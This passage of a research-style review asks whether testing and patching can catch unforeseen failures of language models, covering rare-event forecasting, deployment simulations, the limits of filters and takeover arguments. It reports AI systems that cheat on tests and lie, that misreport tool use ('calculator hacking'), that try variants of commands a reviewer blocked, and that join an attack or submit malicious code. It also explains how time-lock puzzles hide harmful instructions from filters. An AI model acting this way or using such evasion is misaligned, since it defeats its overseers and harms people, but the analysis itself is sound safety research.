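With only 40 reports the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution, as long as the samples are independent. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

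1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N).

At 95% confidence, the guaranteed bound on the error is 83 percentage points for 40 reports, which is almost useless, and about 5 points for 10,000 reports. The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound, but a developer with a few dozen reports shouldn't treat an estimate of 15% as precise.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose the estimate as a test of whether software is ready for release. It is slightly too high on average, because some kinds seen once are common ones that happened to turn up only once, so they call it an upper bound. But it can easily be too low in a single sample. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value only 53% of the time.

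The reports must also be a fair sample of what users encounter. In a curated list with one entry for each known jailbreak, every kind would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be 100%. Published research has the same problem, because journals and conferences reward new attacks. If thousands of people copy a jailbreak that spreads online, the repeats push the estimate toward zero.

The estimate also depends on how people sort the reports. If four of the six single reports in the example came from four different low-resource languages, a developer who counted all languages as one kind would have only two single reports left, and the estimate would fall to 5%.

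The estimate applies only to the system as it stands. If a bug stops all users at the sign-in screen, fixing it exposes them to any faults past that screen, which the old reports don't cover. Making a language model more capable can likewise expose new faults, as the Base64 results showed.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme compared this to ecologists sampling insects in a rainforest. Over a total of 8.2 months of running time on six open-source programs, the estimates became more accurate as testing went on, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results. But Böhme claims only that the rare behaviors found so far provide information about undiscovered behaviors within the fuzzer's search space.

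Automated jailbreak testing has the same limit. An attacker model that writes only in English might go a million prompts without finding a new kind of failure, and its Good–Turing estimate would then be close to zero. That would be a good estimate of whether this attacker will find anything new, but it would not cover someone who writes in Zulu, whose prompts come from a different distribution. The method assumes a single unchanging distribution, and that assumption no longer holds after an unanticipated shift.

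*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to deployed machine learning systems. It estimates how often a system will meet situations where its data has too few examples or none, and connects this to when the system should decline to answer. The estimate would help a developer notice thin coverage, but someone still has to decide what counts as a separate situation.

### Forecasting rare behavior

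In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts than the one they test.

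They first convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores then follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

log(1/n) ≈ aQ(n) + b,

with a negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line.

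Suppose, for illustration, that the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the fitted line, it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 is therefore about 2%, far higher than for any prompt in the test.

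Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for sets of up to 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes far more sampling.

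Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced that cost. They shifted a model's internal states to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the shift. If the altered model q produces an answer 100 times as often as the original model p, that answer counts for only 1/100. For k sampled answers, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

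where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This technique, importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Their results also show how much testing a single response can miss. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 plain harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Whether a gap counts as closed can therefore depend on how many responses the tester samples.

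Small changes in wording also mattered a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original would have needed about a million samples to see one failure.

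They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both sets. The result is good evidence about new wordings of known requests, but much weaker evidence about new requests, and weaker still about new families.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that importance sampling can also break down when the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original produces. Suppose the original model fails in a certain way once in 10,000 answers, and the altered one once in 10 million. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model will almost certainly contain no such failure, and the estimate will be too low with no sign that anything is wrong. People build the altered model around the harms they have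 in mind, so this is most likely to happen with harms they haven't thought of.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of the altered one and gives more of the budget to partly written answers that look informative. It describes rare-event analysis of language models as still at an early stage.

Better sampling methods still require specifying where the prompts come from. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real ones share a distribution, and state that they did not study shifts between the two. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimates how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources, makes its figures conditional on an explicit reference distribution of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that their worst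 case is easier to forecast from a small set of new tasks. It simulates deployment by splitting a set of tasks at random, so both parts come from the same source.

When inputs shift in a way nobody anticipated, the fitted line describes the wrong distribution. For example, a forecast based on direct requests to GPT-4o would have contained no information about how it responds to the same requests in the past tense.

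### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has tested forecasts against what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. They used the rate of misbehavior in these answers as a forecast. The replayed coding tasks in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra follow the same idea. OpenAI now uses such simulations in its safety review before release.

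Most of the simulation's forecasts for three GPT-5 models were within a factor of two to five of the real rates of misbehavior. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each of 20 kinds of misbehavior would stay as common as in the previous model. They did better on larger changes, which matter more, beating that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

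The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

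They also measured the effect of using out-of-date conversations. Using public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so ordinary drift in what people ask seems to make these forecasts less accurate but still usable.

Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehavior that no one had listed. After GPT-5.4's release, an automated audit of about 700,000 items of real traffic found none. They had calculated in advance that the audit should detect any new kind occurring in at least 0.003% of traffic. The rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004% for this sample, but only if the audit would recognize a failure that occurred just once. Williams and colleagues instead required ten occurrences, assumed that the audit never misses a kind that common, and allowed for up to ten new kinds.

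The assumption about the audit is hard to check. In a later simulation on older data, the audit picked out calculator hacking, which had been new with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it involves only one, relatively common behavior. The traffic also excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the 0.003% figure doesn't apply to them.

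Of all these methods, the audit comes closest to looking for unanticipated failures, because it samples what users do and doesn't need a list of faults. But it can miss rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. More data would make rare failures easier to find, but before release the conversations come from users of an older model, so they leave out requests those users never made because the model couldn't handle them. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do. People who used GPT-3.5 Turbo had little reason to write to it in Base64, so replaying their conversations would probably have revealed very little about GPT-4's failures there.

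## Arguments about whether finding and fixing can cover the unforeseen

A forecast from sampled inputs applies only to inputs like those in the sample. For other inputs, people have to argue from how models learn and how developers repair them. Optimists expect the methods that closed the known gaps to keep working as models improve, while pessimists expect them to fail in the most dangerous cases, where developers may not get a chance to repair the model.

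### The case for optimism

The optimistic argument is that broader safety training should fix the known gaps if narrow training caused them. Safety training covered far less than pretraining did, and models failed on what it missed (mismatched generalization). This explanation fits the language gaps well, but it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face less well, since they joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

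Optimists can also point out that developers haven't had to close every gap separately. Training in 43 languages protected models in 16 others, and OpenAI reported that training o1 to reason about a safety policy made it more resistant to jailbreaks in general. But the protection has sometimes failed where few people would have expected, such as when o1-preview received requests in the past tense.

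On this argument, more capable models also understand unfamiliar inputs better, so they should recognize harm in forms nobody has tested. GPT-5.2, for instance, misunderstood fewer requests in African languages than GPT-4o and gave fewer harmful answers. But a model that understands more can also do harm in more ways. Suppose a model can act on 3% of unfamiliar harmful requests and its successor can act on 60% (invented numbers). The share of those actionable requests that the model fails to refuse then has to fall to a twentieth of its old value just to keep the overall rate of harmful responses constant.

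So the argument gives some reason to expect a newer model to do better on a typical new kind of input, but much less reason to expect it to do better on every new kind.

In January 2026, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, made a well-informed version of this case in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). He writes that models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on tests and lied, which worried him enough in 2025 to write an internal memo. By the end of that year, he was more optimistic than ever. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke misbehavior in another and a third grades the result. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did much better than Opus 4 had in May.

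Leike's main lesson is that simple fixes work very well. To address the family of failures that includes blackmail, Anthropic added training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model, and the failure rate was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on. Anthropic also found that one dataset was increasing Opus 4.5's evaluation awareness, its tendency to treat situations as possible tests. Removing that dataset reduced both evaluation awareness and misalignment in the final model, which is some evidence that the good results didn't come mainly from evaluation awareness.

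Six months after Leike wrote this, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's project. If Mythos 5 also did well in the older blackmail scenarios, that success didn't carry over to long hacking tasks. An optimist could count the later Claude models as another successful fix, though the doubts about evaluation awareness would still apply.

Leike acknowledges a limit to his argument, which is that today's repairs depend on people reading a model's output and understanding what went wrong. Once they no longer can, he expects alignment to feel like improving a score on a test that developers can't inspect and don't fully trust. He proposes building an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research, while people can still check its work, and having it tackle the harder problem. A reader objects in the comments that closely related models would tend to make the same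 subtle mistakes, with no independent group of researchers to catch them.

A similar view appears in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document that Leike commented on. It rates most current language models as pretty well aligned but still considers the larger problem unsolved.

### Learning through gradual deployment

In March 2025, OpenAI argued in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next AI system safe is to learn from the use of the current one. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, but says it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden step. On that earlier view, developers should treat each system with more caution than its abilities seem to require, which is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2.

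The company also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In doing so, it concedes much of the skeptics' argument, because a new model trained in a new way is itself a distribution shift for the safety methods.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to where the statement puts the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks it inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, drew the opposite conclusion to OpenAI's from the same uncertainty. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it.

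A later case partly supports both sides. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some of the company's staff access to a model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. Gradual use exposed unanticipated failures before a wider release, but this worked only because people noticed the failures and the failures were mild enough for OpenAI to respond afterward.

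### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a former website about AI alignment and mathematics, explains why a series of patches might never end. Suppose an AI chooses whatever scores best by some criterion, and it chooses X. The developers dislike X, so they add a penalty for X and anything they consider similar. The AI's next choice may well be X′, the strategy most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty, because whatever made X score well probably makes X′ score well too. For example, if developers tell an AI to make people happy but forbid it to give them heroin, it may find another drug with much the same effect.

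Arbital argues that this is foreseeable under three conditions. The AI must be searching for something that meets its criterion. There must also be too many possible strategies for anyone to list all those close to X. A developer could check every square in tic-tac-toe, but not every chemical. Finally, the AI must lack an exact definition of what people want. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its developers don't need an endless series of patches to define a good position.

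Most language gaps don't meet the search condition, because a chatbot that answers a harmful request in Zulu isn't searching for a way around its training. With language games, an attacker searches and can switch to a close variant whenever a developer blocks a game. Agents can also search on their own. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried close variants of commands that a reviewer had blocked.

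*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers the reply that an AI could learn from the patches, inferring what the developers object to and avoiding other things of that kind instead of treating each patch as a separate obstacle. Something like this may be achievable, since GPT-6 Astra didn't try to get around the reviewer in the same test, which OpenAI built after training the model.

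Arbital's article already contains an objection to part of this reply. People can call a strategy "low-value" in one word, but the word stands for a very complicated set of judgments, and a few labeled examples are unlikely to cover them all. The objection is somewhat weaker now because pretraining gives language models detailed representations of human concepts, including harm. A few examples may only need to connect one of these representations to the model's behavior, and the AttentionSwitch defense needed only 30 examples. But a concept learned from human writing could still be unreliable for strategies that people have never written about.

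Arbital recommends specifying what an AI may do instead of adding to a list of what it may not. The UK AI Security Institute added a rule of this kind to Astra's instructions, ruling out anything not listed as in scope. The rule made attacks much rarer but didn't end them.

### Faults that nobody notices

Finding and fixing also depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but the customers are no better off and the company loses its means of finding faults.

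Wentworth thinks that training a model on human feedback has the same effect. It rewards answers that look good to the reviewer, including bad answers whose faults the reviewer misses. This can happen even with weak models and without any intention to deceive. For example, the judge model in the multilingual tests led by Singapore's institute often passed harmful answers that opened with a warning. A model trained with that judge could have learned to add warnings to harmful answers rather than stop giving them.

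People can also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works perfectly, but the person never asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded gasoline is a real case of slow feedback. Its harm took decades of widespread use to appear, so no short laboratory test would have revealed it.

Wentworth concludes from this that researchers who want to reduce the risk of extinction should focus on cases where trial and error isn't enough to align AI, because where it is enough, people will probably survive anyway. This is reasonable advice for choosing what to study, but it doesn't establish how likely those cases are.

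Developers have ways to look for faults that reviewers miss, such as automated audits, replayed conversations and measurements of internal states. How well these work has to be tested, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

Whether people can find and repair a fault therefore depends on two things: whether they notice it, and whether they notice it in time.

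| | Developers can still repair it | It is too late to repair |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the fault | GPT-4 answers harmful requests in a low-resource language | Someone finds a dangerous gap in an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it |
| People don't notice the fault | A model gives subtly biased advice until a researcher happens to study it | An agent behaves well until it has enough control to prevent anyone from correcting it |

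In nearly all the closed gaps, as in the GPT-4 example, anyone who could read the answer could see the failure, a single harmful answer seldom did irreversible damage, and the developer could train the next model differently. Even if developers had fixed every such gap, that would be little evidence about the other three cases.

### When there may be only one try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, are mainly concerned with the hypothetical agent in the table. As *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes their argument, a superintelligent AI would have its own goals and would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Humanity would be in its way. Developers would have only one chance to give it the right values, since a failure would leave nobody to try again.

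Optimists often answer that developers will learn from weaker systems first. Yudkowsky responds in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) with examples from engineering and war, including the Mars Observer probe, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapors most likely leaked past a valve, built up during 11 months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, understood the physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth would have fully reproduced those 11 months.

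His other space example is a failure that disabled the means of repair. Engineers had designed the Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so it could receive no further updates. Retraining is a similar way to repair AI, and it works only as long as people can tell that a model needs it and the model can't prevent it.

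Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier attempts but claims they may not learn enough. Readers debate this in the comments on the essay *Irretrievability*, and one of them quotes earlier statements by several researchers. Paul Christiano expected experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot about alignment. Sam Marks pointed out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some failures to study. Joe Carlsmith noted that people can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Several commenters conclude that the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones.

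Analogies can't settle whether a single try will succeed. Yudkowsky also cites the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War and Germany bypassed in 1940. A commenter notes that Germany had only one try too, and its plan succeeded. Having only one try makes failure more serious and removes the chance to correct it, but it doesn't determine how likely failure is.

Another comment uses control theory to frame the problem more usefully. Control depends on whether people can observe and correct a system faster than it can go off course. Gradual improvement in AI helps only if people's ability to observe and correct it keeps up.

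A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls this problem a distribution shift. People can observe failures and learn from them only up to a certain point, after which a failure kills them. Even if AI progresses smoothly past that point, safety methods developed before it still have to work afterward.

People have been describing this shift for years, so it isn't unforeseen in the way the past tense was. But nobody can test for it directly, because a direct test would bring it about. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can simulate these situations, but a model may recognize the simulation.

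Carlsmith thinks there is a path to safety through controlling both an AI's motives and the options open to it. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes one of the book's central arguments. Lawfare's review also calls the book's thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a takeover, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports an intermediate estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

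### Goodman's riddle and time-limited goals

Some philosophers argue that testing can't establish alignment at all, even for models that pose no risk of a takeover. The argument goes back to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. Because the two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, something besides the observations has to justify preferring green.

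Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, applies this to AI in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American. He compares a model that has learned to tell the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Both would give the same results on every test before that date. Since there are infinitely many functions of the second kind, Arvan concludes that no safety test could reliably show that a model is aligned.

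The date Arvan chose has passed, but anyone can choose a later one. His logical point is correct, because no finite set of observed answers rules out every function that fits those answers and misbehaves elsewhere. The same is true of bridges, medicines and people. Arvan suggests controlling AI as societies control people, through policing and incentives, but the evidence that these methods work is also finite and so has the same weakness.

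The fact that tests can't rule this out would make them useless only if all the functions were about equally likely. But learning systems are more likely to produce some generalizations than others, often including simpler ones, and statistical learning theory depends on restrictions or preferences of this sort.

Suppose, as an idealization, that each extra bit needed to describe a function halves its prior probability. If specifying a switch to lying on a particular date takes 30 more bits, the prior odds of that function against plain truth-telling are about one in a billion. There are many possible dates, but a million such functions would together have odds of only about one in a thousand, and even infinitely many bad functions can have a small total probability.

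This is a good answer to arbitrary dates, but a much weaker one to bad rules that are simple and fit the training rewards, such as "behave well when someone might be checking". Li and colleagues' experiment with cheese preferences shows that two simple values can fit the same chats, so a preference for simplicity may not determine which one a model learns.

D'Amour and colleagues provide evidence that the ambiguity matters in practice. Their models came from the same training procedure and presumably shared its biases, yet they behaved differently on unfamiliar data when only the random seed changed. This finding covers the systems they trained and doesn't prove that every model has the same problem. The problem can arise without malice or an attacker. A developer could check for it by training several copies and comparing them on unusual inputs. Any disagreement would reveal a problem, though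 the copies could also agree and all be wrong.

Looking inside a model gives researchers information that its answers alone can't provide. A model that lies after a certain date needs some way to represent the date and act on it, and researchers might find that mechanism. Arvan would reply that researchers still have to interpret a limited set of observations. He is right that this rules out certainty, but people seldom require certainty before relying on something.

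### Limits on filters

Developers who can't be sure a model is safe might put a filter in front of it to block whatever its training missed. Ball, Gluch and colleagues examine the limits of this approach in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025).

Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles. A person can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long series of steps that nobody knows how to shorten. Someone hides a harmful instruction inside a puzzle, within a prompt that looks innocent. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A much faster filter can't solve it, so to the filter the prompt looks like any harmless one. It could block every prompt, but Ball and colleagues require it to let harmless prompts through. They prove similar results for other arrangements:

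| Filter's task | Filters covered by the proof | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Block harmful prompts | Filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Block harmful prompts when the attacker and the model share a secret key | All filters that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
| Block harmful prompts when the model has a public key, which the filter also knows | All filters that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
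| Block harmful answers | Efficient filters, including some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Edit prompts to make them safe | Efficient filters limited to certain kinds of edits | Some watermarks survive those edits |

(Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.)

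These proofs show only that there are models for which filtering fails, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they construct are contrived. They respond that security flaws which once looked artificial later caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract. The proof about answers also assumes that harm can be hard to recognize, since a filter could easily block obvious harm.

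The results also concern deliberate concealment, so they don't show how often a filter would miss an accidental failure, and most of the known gaps needed no cryptography. The results don't cover filters with full access to the model's internal states either. Ball and colleagues conclude that good judgment has to be part of the model itself, which makes it more important how well the model's own training generalizes.

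### What a guarantee of transfer would require

*Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit account of when training on one kind of input should help with another. For the paper, researchers at Huawei trained three open reasoning models on trick questions, or *cunning data*. The 72,000 questions came from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd puzzles, such as whether homework becomes completely correct if you delete all the wrong answers. The researchers wanted to teach the models to look past misleading wording, which might also help them notice a harmful request in disguise.

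During training, a frozen copy of each model received a hint about the trick, and the model, without the hint, learned to match the copy's word probabilities. Some versions then received ordinary safety training on about 5,000 examples, none of them jailbreaks. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe or questionable answers to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Trick questions only | Safety training only | Trick questions, then safety training |
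|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

On this test, the trick questions alone helped more than safety training alone. Safety training did as well or better on the other two jailbreak tests. Combining them beat safety training alone on all three tests with every model, by an average of 12 percentage points. Over-refusal rose by at most 2 points. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once and didn't try removing the trick questions that concerned safety, which were about 1% of the total. When they added the trick questions to a stronger safety method, the average failure rate fell only from 17.4% to 15.1%.

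To explain the transfer, they divide a prompt into its meaning and its surface, such as wording and framing. A disguise changes the surface but leaves the meaning alone. They then assume that the model's internal state depends on the two in a simple linear way, and prove a limit on how far a new disguise can shift that state:

average shift ≤ ρ × (C cos α + L sin α).

Here ρ is the size of the surface change, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of surface change that training covered. C is small if the model has learned to answer a sufficiently varied set of trick questions accurately. L is the model's sensitivity to surface changes that training didn't cover.

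Suppose ρ is 1, C is 0.1 and L is 2 (invented values). If the new disguise lies entirely within what training covered, α is zero and the limit is 0.1. If α is 10 degrees, the limit rises to about 0.45, most of it from the uncovered part. If α is 90 degrees, the limit is 2, and further success on the trick questions lowers it only if L also falls. Wang and colleagues describe low overlap as "not guaranteed by this training data", so the model may still succeed.

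A second result turns the shift into a limit on the failure rate:

failures on disguised prompts ≤ share of plain prompts with a margin of γ or less + (B/γ) × average shift.

The margin measures how far the model is from making the wrong decision, γ is any positive cutoff, and B is how strongly the decision responds to changes in the internal state. A model that refuses undisguised harmful requests by only a small margin therefore gets little protection, even against a disguise that training covered.

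Wang and colleagues didn't measure the overlap or the other geometric quantities in their models, and they treat the mathematics as a qualitative explanation. To derive a guarantee from it for disguises nobody has thought of, a developer would have to show either that every possible disguise lies within the covered directions or that L is small in all other directions. The developer can't verify the first condition from a list of known attacks, and verifying the second would require knowing how the model responds to surface changes in general, which can't be learned from more examples alone.

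The result also assumes that the disguise does not change the correct decision, which is true of a good translation but not of many changes in an agent's circumstances.
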